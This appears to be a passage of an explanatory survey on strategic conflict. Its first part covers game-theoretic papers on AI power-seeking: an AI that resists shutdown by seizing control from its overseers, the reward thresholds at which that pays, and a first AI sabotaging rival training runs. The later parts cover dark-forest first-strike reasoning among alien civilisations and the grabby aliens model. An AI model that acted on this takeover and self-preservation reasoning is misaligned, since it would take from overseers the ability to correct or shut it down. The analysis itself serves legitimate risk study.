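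A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that a system could avoid being manipulated by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from becoming a disaster.

### Making a clash less costly

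*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) offers a way to limit the damage without deciding who should give in. Before playing Chicken, the two sides agree to play a replacement game with better payoffs. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| What the players choose | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
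| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the example, the second player can also concede, which gives it 0 and the first player 8. It would normally never do this, because swerving always gives it more. But the players can agree that if the first dares and the second swerves in the replacement game, the second will really concede and the first will pay it 3 of its 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both dare in the replacement game, they hold a lottery that makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each.

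Every payoff in the new game is half the old payoff, plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are the same. If they play it as they would have played the original, neither can end up worse off, whatever each believed about who would back down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments makes such improvements much more common in randomly generated games.

The method doesn't stop both players from daring, and it requires an agreement that they can enforce. They would also have to reach that agreement before either committed to playing aggressively in the original game, so two systems that raced to commit before they met could miss the chance to agree.

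### Would an AI build a stronger successor?

A weaker side can bargain because it can still inflict losses in a war. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models a world without this protection. In its "jungle" model, adapted from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, an agent can take everything from anyone weaker. The stronger agent loses nothing by taking, and the weak cannot form coalitions. An AI that cares only about making paperclips starts with no power, but it can use resources to become stronger.

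Suppose 100 people have one unit of resources each, and an AI that uses resources to make paperclips must spend 40y² units to become stronger than a fraction y of them. If it overpowers the weakest half, it gains 50 units and spends 10, which leaves 40. If it overpowers everyone, it gains 100 and spends 40, which leaves 60 for paperclips, so it takes everything. If it had to spend 100y² units instead, it would stop halfway, with 25 units left. The AI doesn't want power for its own sake, and seeks more only as long as the additional resources it gains are worth more than those it spends to get them.

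Gans then assumes that an AI could become stronger only by switching on another AI that specialised in accumulating power. This specialist would have a different goal and would be stronger than the paperclip maker, so it could take all the paperclip maker's resources. The paperclip maker would face the same control problem that people face with AI, so it would leave the specialist switched off. The paperclip maker could still build an AI for research, since that AI could not take anything by force.

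The paperclip maker might try to build a specialist whose only goal was to serve it. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be sure it had gathered enough power, so it would keep using resources the paperclip maker wanted for paperclips. But he concedes that his conclusion fails if an AI can make itself stronger while keeping its original goals.

That exception is large, because an AI that could reliably copy its goals into a stronger version of itself would risk little by doing so. Gans also considers only one AI that can choose whether to build a successor. If several had that choice, one that held back could lose everything to a rival's successor. Each might then build a stronger AI that it could not control, expecting the others to do the same.

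### When would a system turn on its overseers?

The preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when an AI would seize control from people who might switch it off. The AI gets 1 unit of reward in each period while it runs, and its overseers shut it down with probability p in any period. It values each period's reward at γ (gamma) times that of the period before. It can permanently remove the threat of shutdown by giving up one period's reward and a further amount C.

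Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The AI therefore takes over if

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period, the limit is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to escape. If γ is 0.9 and the chance of shutdown is 10 percent, the limit is about 3.7.

Nervous overseers make the problem worse. With γ at 0.99, raising the chance of shutdown from 1 to 5 percent per period raises the limit from about 49 to 82, and lowering the chance to 0.1 percent reduces the limit to about 8. The same formula could describe a rival AI that might disable the first one, and the two could then fall into a Hobbesian trap.

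Saklakov concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would lose by taking over. If the AI would not lose, overseers who understood this would shut it down first. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing and C were 1, the AI in the first example would need a better than 52 percent chance of success to gain by trying. The model also leaves out the kind of settlement considered in Fearon's theory, because the overseers cannot offer a deal, such as a binding promise to make shutdown less likely.

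### The first system and those that follow

An AI system that believes it has no equal may want to prevent anyone from building one. In the jungle model, it would lose everything if a stronger agent arrived. Suppose a system with γ at 0.99 expects a 1 percent chance in each period that a later system will permanently displace it. By Saklakov's arithmetic, it would do better to spend up to about half its income in every period on prevention that worked perfectly.

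The prospect of a settlement would weaken an AI system's motive to prevent a successor. If the system expected to keep half its income after a successor arrived, it would be willing to spend only about a quarter of its income on prevention. It would have even less reason to interfere if the successor shared its goals or agreed to merge with it.

Stopping a rival early might also seem easier, because a first system might need only to corrupt the rival's training run, whereas a finished rival could defend itself. But the system might be wrong to believe it was first. A laboratory could have kept an equally capable system secret, and sabotage could then start a war between equals. The first system might also hold back for fear of older powers that it had not detected.

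If no system gained a decisive lead, many comparable ones might coexist. The draft paper *The polarity problem* suggests that a world with several powerful AGIs tends to be safer than a world with one. A mistake in one system's goals would not necessarily determine the whole outcome, and other systems could resist an aggressor. Coalitions, which the jungle model rules out, are important for such resistance. If three systems have strengths of 40, 30 and 30, the two weaker ones can together defeat the strongest.

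More systems also create more chances for a clash. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 1 percent chance of holding incompatible commitments, independently of the others, the chance of at least one clash would be about 36 percent. A shared rule for dividing resources could reduce this risk. Saklakov conjectures that a single system with nothing to lose from seizing power could draw all the others into conflict.

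Unequal growth could also break up a balance of power. If the strongest of the three systems grew by 20 percent per period and the other two by 10 percent, it would be stronger than both together by the fifth period. The weaker two would have to contain it before then, by agreement or by force, and it might attack as soon as it saw them combining.

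## Should a civilisation that finds another strike first?

A civilisation that detected another around a nearby star could attack it, contact it or do neither. It would have to choose without knowing what the other wanted, how fast the other was advancing or whether anyone else was watching. The best-known answer comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin and the sequel to *The Three-Body Problem*. Liu compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters, each of whom stays silent and shoots anyone he finds.

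The argument behind this image has four premises.

1. Survival is a civilisation's primary need.
2. Civilisations grow, but resources remain finite.
3. Neither of two civilisations can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful.
4. A weaker civilisation may advance so quickly that it overtakes a stronger one.

The conclusion is that a civilisation should hide, and should destroy any other it finds. The Wallfacer Project's *Cosmic Civilization Theory* explains that premises 1 and 2 are the axioms of "cosmic sociology", an academic discipline that Liu invented.

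The argument also assumes that the strike will destroy its target and that nobody else will punish the attacker. A civilisation can rule out such punishment only if it believes that no third civilisation exists.

Much of the formal literature takes this belief for granted. Dam's preprint *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) examines sixteen treatments of the decision to strike first, nine about civilisations and seven from the theory of conflict. Ten assume that the deciding agent knows everyone who can act. Dam did not select the sixteen by any rule, so the count doesn't describe the literature as a whole. However, the answers on whether to strike first do differ with the number of players.

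### Two players without a common language

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that first contact could become a Hobbesian trap. According to Dam, they apply a two-player game of the Cold War to humanity and an alien civilisation. The illustrative payoffs below, which are those of the civilisation that chooses the row, produce a game of this kind.

| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour attacks |
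|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Attack | 3 | 2 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, and neither then has a reason to attack. But if each expects the other to attack, each does better by attacking too. If p is the chance that the neighbour holds back, holding back is worth 4p and attacking is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so attacking is better whenever p is below two thirds. At even odds, attacking is worth 2.5 and holding back is worth 2. War is therefore the risk-dominant outcome, meaning the one that results when each side thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold back.

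Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think that two civilisations could not talk to each other, as people in this position normally would. On the theory of language they rely on, words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a shared setting. A linguist can learn an unknown language by watching people point, trade and react, but a radio message arrives without any such setting. A reply could take centuries, which leaves no room for trial and error. Unable to communicate, each side would fall back on the risk-dominant choice.

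Even with a perfect translation, a civilisation might not be able to tell whether its neighbour plans to attack. In the example, a civilisation that planned to attack would get a payoff of 3 instead of 2 if its neighbour held back, so it would send the same peaceful message as an honest one.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated risk to human survival, and that spreading the location of an alien civilisation would be dangerous. But they do not go as far as Liu's hunters. Dam quotes them as saying that it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity ought to strike first.

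The trap also depends on how much the two sides could gain from peace. Steven Firth, in a reply summarised by Koberlein (2023) in *Place Your Bets*, thinks the trap arises because both players put safety ahead of reward. He argues that we would know a good deal about any visitors, because they would have evolved in the same physical universe, built technology, which takes cooperation, and probably survived serious crises. Both sides could also expect large benefits from exchanging knowledge. If these benefits raised the value of mutual peace in the example from 4 to 6, a civilisation would need only 40 percent confidence that its neighbour would stay peaceful in order to hold back itself, and peace would become risk-dominant.

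Firth is right that the result depends on the payoffs. His evidence about the other civilisation's character is weaker, because cooperation within a species implies little about how that species treats outsiders. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) quotes Hobbes's distinction between people who invade for gain, for safety and for reputation. By this distinction, a civilisation that had overcome greed could still attack for safety.

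*Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* models a related choice, whether to send signals at all when a listener may want either to communicate with the sender or to exploit it. In this model, the best policy is to signal at random, with a frequency roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That frequency may be tiny, but there are so many stars that some would still receive a signal. A civilisation that signalled to one star in 10,000 would reach 100 out of a million.

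### Does it help to think about how the other side thinks?

In the matrix, p is given as a number. A more careful civilisation would try to work out what its neighbour was likely to do. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates two civilisations that do this.

Each civilisation has a technology level between 0 and 1 that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A higher level lets it observe and attack over a greater distance, and above about 0.96 it can reach the whole simulated universe. At every step, one civilisation picked at random can attack, hide or do nothing. Hiding makes its technology look weaker from outside. An attack always destroys a weaker civilisation within range. A destroyed civilisation loses 1 point and returns to the start of its development.

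Kuusela and Roy varied how many points a civilisation loses for attacking, mainly to represent moral reluctance. A selfish civilisation loses none, while a "weakly universalist" one loses 0.1. They also varied how deeply the civilisations reason. At level 1, a civilisation assumes its neighbour acts at random. At level 2, it assumes its neighbour is a level-1 reasoner with aims and beliefs of its own.

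The most relevant experiments give a strong civilisation some reason to think that a weaker one will overtake it.

| What the strong civilisation is and believes | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, and sure its neighbour is too | Always attacks | Always attacks |
| Weakly universalist, and sure its neighbour is too | Attacks more often the surer it is of being overtaken | Never attacks |
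| Weakly universalist, but sees a 50 percent chance that its neighbour is selfish | Not tested | Attacks in up to 23 percent of runs |

At level 2, a strong civilisation that knows its neighbour is weakly universalist has no reason to fear an attack. If the neighbour pulled ahead, the strong civilisation could no longer threaten it, so the neighbour would lose 0.1 by attacking and gain nothing. A selfish neighbour would lose nothing by attacking, so a strong civilisation that is unsure of its neighbour's aims still has reason to fear it.

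The title of Kuusela and Roy's paper suggests that deeper reasoning strengthens the trap, but their results support a narrower claim. When weakly universalist civilisations knew each other's aims, thinking about the neighbour's reasoning stopped their attacks, which returned only when they were unsure of those aims. The results don't show whether deeper reasoning made attacks more common, because there is no level-1 comparison under the same uncertainty. The estimated attack rate of 23 percent also has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points. But the strong civilisation attacked between 14 and 23 percent of the time in all four settings where it was most confident of being overtaken, and never attacked when it thought this unlikely.

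Doubt also led the weaker side to hide in roughly 30 to 50 percent of runs, whereas it almost never hid when both sides knew they were weakly universalist.

In this universe, attacks arrive instantly, leave no survivors and have no witnesses, and each civilisation knows where the other is. Kuusela and Roy admit that this last assumption is clearly false, and suggest that later work should study agents who are unsure who else is there.

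### Survivors and witnesses

In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) had already argued that an attacker could not count on any of these advantages. Korhonen first argues that destroying a neighbour that can never become a threat brings no security, while a neighbour that can become one may be able to retaliate.

Korhonen also doubts that competition for resources would be a motive to strike. A civilisation able to cross interstellar space must know how to live for long periods on recycled materials. It could take what it needed from asteroids and gas giants without fighting for an inhabited planet.

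A civilisation would not need to be an advanced empire to retaliate. A probe weighing 1,000 kilograms and travelling at half the speed of light would carry the energy of 3.3 gigatons of TNT, about half the yield Korhonen gives for all the world's nuclear weapons. A planet-bound civilisation might have less than a day's warning of its arrival.

The dilemma does not cover a neighbour that is harmless now but may become dangerous later, the case in which a preventive attack is tempting. Korhonen answers that the attack would take too long. Even if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilisations, a generous guess, they would be about 200 light years apart on average. A signal from the target would take about 200 years to reach the attacker, and the attacker's weapons would need at least another 200 to arrive. By then the target might have settled other planets or built weapons of its own.

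A few survivors could be enough to make the attack pointless, because its purpose is permanent safety and their population could recover within two thousand years. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year would become seven billion in little more than 700 years, but that would require growth of 2 percent. At 1 percent, it would take about 1,400 years.

The attacker would also have to worry about witnesses. Any civilisation that saw the attack would learn that the attacker destroys strangers, and might strike it first to avoid being destroyed too. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are colonies of the victim's species, or even of the attacker's own. A greater distance between civilisations gives the victim more time to prepare, but probably means fewer witnesses.

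An attacker also could not be sure that its target was as weak as it looked. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century raider who sees sails off a modern beach resort and concludes that his warship has nothing to fear. An advanced civilisation might even imitate a primitive one to draw out aggressors and destroy them.

Korhonen combines these dangers in one formula. An attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every essential target, hits them all, permanently destroys the victim's power to retaliate, and has no witness able and willing to act. The chance of punishment is therefore

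1 − (P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witness)).

An attacker that is 95 percent sure of each condition faces an 18.5 percent chance of punishment, and one that is 90 percent sure faces 34 percent. An attacker would have to be about 99.75 percent sure of each condition to reduce the chance to 1 percent. Korhonen compares these figures with nuclear strategy, in which the threat of losing 1 to 10 percent of everything seems to deter a state.

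The formula probably overstates the risk in one way, because it treats every failure as leading to punishment. Survivors might be too weak to retaliate or too frightened to draw attention to themselves. But the formula may understate the risk from witnesses. An attacker that has looked for witnesses and found none has little reason to be 95 percent sure that none exist. If it put the chance of a witness that would act at 50 percent, but stayed 95 percent sure of everything else, the chance of punishment would be 57 percent.

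More importantly, the formula leaves out the risk of holding back. If a civilisation saw a 30 percent chance that its neighbour would attack, and the attack would be as bad as the punishment for striking first, it would do better to strike and accept an 18.5 percent chance of punishment. Korhonen makes a strong case that attacking would be dangerous, but a civilisation would still have to compare that danger with the danger of holding back.

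### Does one neighbour imply many?

Jebari and Andrea Asker later argued in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024) that the presence of other civilisations could prevent the trap. They claim that discovering a nearby civilisation would suggest that many others exist unobserved. Since none of these has attacked us, something may be restraining them. If humanity and its new neighbour both reasoned this way, each would expect the other to hold back.

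It is plausible to infer from one neighbour that there are many. Suppose astronomers give a 10 percent chance that the galaxy is crowded and a 90 percent chance that it is nearly empty. In a crowded galaxy they would find a neighbour this close half the time, and in a nearly empty one, once in a thousand times. Finding a neighbour would then raise the probability of a crowded galaxy to 98 percent. This assumes that the two civilisations arose separately. If they shared an origin, as Korhonen thinks likely for most neighbours, finding one would imply much less about the rest of the galaxy.

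Inferring restraint from the existence of many civilisations is harder to defend. A dark forest, in which civilisations hide and destroy any others they find out of fear, would also be quiet, and its inhabitants might not have noticed us yet. The best evidence would be how long the neighbour had been visible without anyone destroying it. Suppose that a visible civilisation in a dark forest has a 50 percent chance of surviving each thousand years, while with restraint it always survives. An observer who began with even odds between the two would put restraint at 52 percent if the neighbour had been visible for a century, and at 99.9 percent if it had been visible for 10,000 years.

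Earth's history could provide similar evidence. Korhonen notes that a distant civilisation might have detected life here long before anyone built a radio, and if so, it is hard to explain why humanity still exists. This is evidence against the existence of civilisations that destroy any planet with life, but weaker evidence against those that wait for signs of technology, because our signals have not travelled far.

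Jebari and Asker leave open what the restraining mechanism is, but the case for striking first depends on it. Fear of witnesses would restrain the neighbour as well as everyone else. If distance made attacks impossible, there would be nothing to fear and nothing to gain by striking first. But if civilisations had survived only by staying hidden, hiding would no longer protect one whose neighbour had just found it.

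Given the payoff matrix above, any such mechanism would have to make each side at least two-thirds confident in the other. A neighbour that had lived openly for 10,000 years might inspire that much confidence, but one that had only just become visible would not.

### When the others also want to strike

*Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) turns several episodes of Liu's story into formal games. In one game, two civilisations know of each other and know that undiscovered ones may exist. Either the known neighbour or an undiscovered civilisation may destroy anyone who reveals their position, so each of the two does best to stay hidden whatever the other does.

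In another game, which Dam describes as a volunteer's dilemma, several civilisations discover the same planet. Each wants it destroyed but would prefer that another civilisation strike. Suppose each gains 10 if the planet is destroyed, and any civilisation that strikes loses 1. With two civilisations, each strikes with probability 0.9 in equilibrium, and the planet survives 1 percent of the time. With ten, each strikes only about 23 percent of the time because it hopes that another will, but the planet survives less than 8 percent of the time. However many civilisations find the planet, the chance that at least one strikes stays above 90 percent.

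The presence of witnesses therefore doesn't guarantee restraint. Witnesses protect the newly discovered planet if they would punish an attack. If they share the attacker's fear, their presence only makes any particular one of them less likely to strike. In a 2015 article that Dam quotes, Chao Yu expects a stronger civilisation to witness the attack and come looking for the attacker. Yu concludes that a civilisation that discovers another should keep to itself and not try to eliminate it.

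### What if nobody can know who else is there?

A civilisation rarely knows which kinds of witness exist, or whether any do. Dam calls a list of players open when no agent can be sure that its own list is complete. The question in the model is then how far an agent that has located a neighbour can base its decision about that neighbour on what it knows of it.

The agent chooses once whether to strike the neighbour, collaborate with it or do neither. The model has a first step and then n later ones. The agent wants to exist for as long as possible, measured by the expected number of steps that it survives to begin. If nobody attacks it during a step, it survives that step with probability a. Nobody attacks it in the first step. After that, an unobserved third party may attack the agent, help it or strike the neighbour, and this response may depend on what the agent did.

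Suppose the neighbour is known to be an aggressor that will attack in every later step. Let a be 0.9 and let n, the number of later steps, be 2. The aggressor's attack succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the agent's strike succeeds 90 percent. If no third party acts, the agent's chances of still existing are as follows.

| At the start of | If it strikes | If it does neither |
|---|---|---|
| The first step | 1 | 1 |
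| The second step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The third step | 0.730 | 0.008 |
| Expected steps | 2.63 | 1.91 |

The two choices differ only in the last step. If the agent has struck, the aggressor is probably gone before it can attack. Otherwise, the agent faces an attack that is almost certain to succeed. Striking is therefore better by 0.722 steps, a margin Dam calls m.

A third party could reverse this result. Suppose it would have destroyed the aggressor anyway, and would then protect the agent if the agent had done neither but attack the agent if it had struck. If that protection almost never failed, the agent would get nearly 2.8 steps by doing neither and only about 1.9 by striking. The difference is a(n − 1), here 0.9 steps, which is the largest loss third parties could impose on the agent for having struck.

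Let w be the probability that a third party acts. In the worst case, striking gains the agent m with probability 1 − w and loses it a(n − 1) with probability w. Striking is therefore sure to be better in expectation as long as w is no more than

m / (m + a(n − 1)).

In the example, this is 0.722/1.622, or 0.445. Below that figure, the agent can strike without a view on what third parties want. Above it, striking may still be better, but the agent needs some reason to think that third parties would not respond in the most unfavourable way.

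The threshold falls as the agent looks further ahead, from 0.398 over six later steps to 0.039 over two hundred. Even without any attack, the agent has a 10 percent chance of ending in each step, which limits how many steps striking can add to its expected life. But a protector that removed nearly all danger could keep it going to the end of the period. If Dam rules out help, the thresholds for two, six and two hundred steps are all about 0.47. The 0.039 figure therefore depends on the possibility of a nearly perfect protector, which a civilisation might reasonably consider far-fetched.

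Distance can raise the threshold, because a third party cannot respond to an attack before it learns of it. In the case with six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the first response cannot arrive before the fifth step. But the agent can rely on this higher threshold only if it knows that no third party is closer, and in Dam's model it can never be certain of that.

### A strike that turns another attacker away

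Third parties can make a strike more dangerous, but Dam shows that a strike can also save the attacker from one of them, even if it frightens nobody.

Suppose a strong hostile civilisation knows where the agent is and can attack only once. A weak one does not know, but would find out if the agent struck. If the agent does nothing, the strong civilisation attacks. There is a 90 percent chance that the agent will still be there, and if it is, the attack has a 99 percent chance of success. The attack is therefore worth 0.891 to the strong civilisation, more than the 0.847 it expects from attacking a different target.

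If the agent strikes its neighbour, the weak civilisation notices and attacks first. That attack has only a 10 percent chance of success, but it slightly reduces the value to the strong civilisation of attacking the agent, to 0.803, because the agent may already be gone. The strong civilisation now prefers its other target, so the agent faces a weak attacker instead of a deadly one. Its expected survival is 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does neither.

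The example depends on a narrow range of numbers. If the strong civilisation's other target were worth less than 0.803 to it, it would attack the agent in either case. Nobody has evidence that real civilisations would be in this position, and an agent that has observed neither attacker could hardly plan for it. But the example shows that fear of unknown third parties is not always a reason against striking.

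Dam states that the results "recommend no course". The same kind of limit applies to every choice, including peaceful ones. Suppose a neighbour is known to return any collaboration, and collaborating removes all danger while it lasts and nobody attacks. Over sixty later steps, collaborating is sure to be better than neither collaborating nor attacking only if the chance that a third party acts is at most 0.459. For any choice, the threshold stays below one half if third parties may help as well as harm and may be close enough to respond in the next step. The only exception is an agent that knows every other choice would destroy it.

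### When only two seem to be present

The case for striking first is strongest against a known aggressor, but a civilisation that had only just found its neighbour would seldom know that it was one. Suppose it thinks the neighbour may be either an aggressor or harmless. In Dam's model, striking a harmless neighbour gains nothing, so the expected advantage of striking is proportional to the chance that the neighbour is an aggressor.

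The table applies Dam's figures for two later steps to this case. The middle column gives the limit when third parties might do anything. The last column covers the case where a third party would attack the agent, with near-certain success, if the agent struck, and would otherwise do nothing.

| Chance that the neighbour is an aggressor | Strike if the chance of any third party acting is below | Strike if the chance of a punisher is below |
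|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 99% |
| 50% | 29% | 47% |
| 20% | 14% | 18% |
| 10% | 7% | 9% |

A civilisation that is certain its neighbour will attack has little reason to fear that a third party will punish it for striking first, because it will almost certainly die if it waits. It should hesitate only if it thinks a third party might deal with the neighbour or protect it from attack. When the neighbour is probably harmless, even a small chance of punishment makes restraint better. This comparison assumes that a harmless neighbour does not fight back. If it might, striking would be even worse.

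The belief that only two civilisations are present is therefore most harmful when neither has clear evidence about the other. In this model, a civilisation with no third party to fear does better by striking even if it sees only a 1 percent chance that its neighbour is an aggressor, because striking carries no risk and removes a small danger. If it thinks others may be present, it has a reason to hold back, since they might attack it for striking. They would give it no such reason if they would attack it whatever it did.

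The same doubt could weaken the trap between two civilisations that both want peace. Suppose each thinks there is a one-in-four chance that an unseen witness will punish any attacker, reducing its payoff in the matrix by 2. Attacking is then worth 0.5 less, and a civilisation needs only even odds that its neighbour will hold back, instead of two-to-one odds, to justify holding back itself. If it also knows that its neighbour fears witnesses, it has more reason to expect restraint. But Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis may be right that the two could never understand each other's messages. A civilisation that was sure nobody else was watching might then attack a neighbour that had held back for fear of witnesses.

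## How soon would expanding civilisations meet, and what would happen at the border?

A civilisation that spreads to other stars has an expansion front, the moving edge of the region it has settled. Whether that front ever meets another depends on how many civilisations exist and how fast they travel.

### Is anyone else within reach?

The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the number of stars, the share with habitable planets and the chance that life begins on one. Entering a single best guess for each factor often gives a large number, and the Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we then see no sign of other civilisations.

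In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the paradox comes from treating these guesses as if they were known. Suppose a galaxy like ours is equally likely to produce 200 civilisations on average or only 0.0002. The overall average is 100, yet there is almost an even chance that the galaxy contains none. Real uncertainty about the origin of life covers many more orders of magnitude. When the three researchers used the full ranges and took the silence into account, they found a 53 to 99.6 percent chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 39 to 85 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

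The expansion of space puts most visible galaxies beyond the range of any ship, so a civilisation is more likely to be alone in the region it can reach than in the region it can see. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* estimates that we could ever affect about 4.5 percent of the observable universe's volume. Ord, quoted in the forum post *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, thinks it more likely that we are alone in that region. Even if he is right about the present, another civilisation could arise there before our ships arrive.

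### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when civilisations would meet. It models "grabby" civilisations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. No other civilisation like ours can arise inside their territory. The model has three parameters: how often grabby civilisations appear, how fast they expand, and how strongly their chance of appearing rises with time.

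The third parameter comes from a theory that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Carter supposed that life must pass through several hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T to the power n. If n is six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

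Earth's history gives a rough idea of n. If all the steps happened here, the average gap between them should be about 5.4 billion years divided by n + 1. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. Complex life has 1.1 billion years left here, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and consider three to 12 plausible.

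Humanity seems strangely early by these numbers. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some two thousand times longer, and under the power law advanced life is much more likely to appear on planets with that much time. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

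They explain why humanity appeared so early by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe. After that, no civilisation can arise in an empty region, so any that sees an empty sky must have come early. They then assume that our date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin, and use it to estimate how often these civilisations appear. This works even if humanity never expands, because the estimate needs only the date at which humanity might have started expanding.

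The empty sky also helps us estimate how fast civilisations expand. If a civilisation a billion light years away expands at half the speed of light, its front reaches us a billion years after its first light, and we could see it coming during that time. At nine tenths of the speed of light, we would have only about 110 million years to see it. Slow civilisations should therefore be visible to many more observers than fast ones. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

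On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years. With six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, a quarter of civilisations meet a neighbour within 490 million years and three quarters within 2.2 billion. With 12 steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, those times fall to 190 million and 880 million years.

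If civilisations all keep the galaxies they hold when they meet, each eventually has between 100,000 and 30 million. At the galaxy density given by Hanson and colleagues, neighbouring civilisations would typically be roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart.

Civilisations that don't expand could be closer to us than those that do, but only if very few civilisations become "grabby", meaning that they go on to expand. To expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, we would have to believe that more than ten thousand arise for each one that becomes grabby. A ratio that high would suggest that any civilisation hoping to spread is unlikely to succeed.

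### Are there really hard steps, and would anyone see the front?

The argument from how early we appeared fails if there are no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of the stages that led to them. Evolution had to wait for the environment to change, and each stage then followed without needing much luck. On this view, a longer-lived star doesn't make intelligence a million times more likely. But intelligent life may then be probable on other planets too, which makes it harder to explain why we see no sign of it.

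Another possibility is that long-lived stars rarely have inhabitants. About three quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, which are smaller, dimmer and longer-lived than the Sun, and *Solar Hegemony* (2025) argues that they are unlikely to host observers like us. If so, most of the distant future in which we might have expected to find ourselves is empty, and no deadline is needed to explain why we aren't there. Hanson and colleagues reply that this works only if red dwarfs are almost completely ruled out, rather than just somewhat worse for life, and that the usual reasons for ruling them out, such as flares and the loss of atmospheres, matter less if civilisations can arise in unfamiliar settings such as ocean worlds.

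*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether we would notice an expansion. Machines might spread without harvesting energy on the scale of whole galaxies, so an empty-looking sky would be only weak evidence that nobody is expanding. One infrared survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight, but it could easily have missed one that used less. Hanson and colleagues accept that the edges of expanding civilisations may be hard to see. If so, the empty sky no longer shows that civilisations expand quickly, and astronomers should look for faint circular borders.

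*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds the model in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, because if most regions are occupied, ours is unusual. The model can account for this, since a civilisation like ours can arise only where no expanding civilisation has arrived. The paper also considers the model testable, because it implies that astronomers should search distant regions instead of nearby stars. But a failed search would not refute the model if civilisations expand nearly as fast as the light we would see them by.

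### What should we infer from being here?

The estimate also depends on a philosophical choice about how to treat our own existence as evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from some group of observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers, which makes worlds with more observers like us more probable.

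To see how much this matters, suppose that three descriptions of a large region of space seem equally likely at first, and that we treat ourselves as a random sample from the civilisations that have not yet expanded.

| Description of the region | Civilisations at our date | Later ones | Weight under self-sampling | Weight under self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabby neighbours set a deadline | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
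| No neighbours, and only stars like the Sun support life | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No neighbours, and long-lived stars support life too | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

Self-indication gives a 98 percent chance of grabby neighbours, because the region with such neighbours contains by far the most civilisations like ours. Self-sampling gives only about 50 percent, because our date is equally typical in the first two regions. But if we are sure that long-lived stars support life, the second region is ruled out and self-sampling gives 99 percent.

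The Center on Long-Term Risk found a similar pattern in a much fuller model. Under self-indication, one should be almost certain that many grabby civilisations will arise in the region our signals could ever reach. Under the kind of self-sampling that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use, one should be about 85 percent confident that none will, unless one is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare, and thinks that exact copies of them elsewhere will make the same choice, should act as if about 40 grabby civilisations arise in a region the size of the one we can affect.

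*Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, a reply on Hanson's blog, praises Tristan Cook's report but disputes his claim that part of the original analysis may be mistaken. Resolving that dispute would not show which assumption about observers is right. A civilisation that could not decide between the two assumptions would have little basis for being sure it was alone.

### What it would mean to see a front

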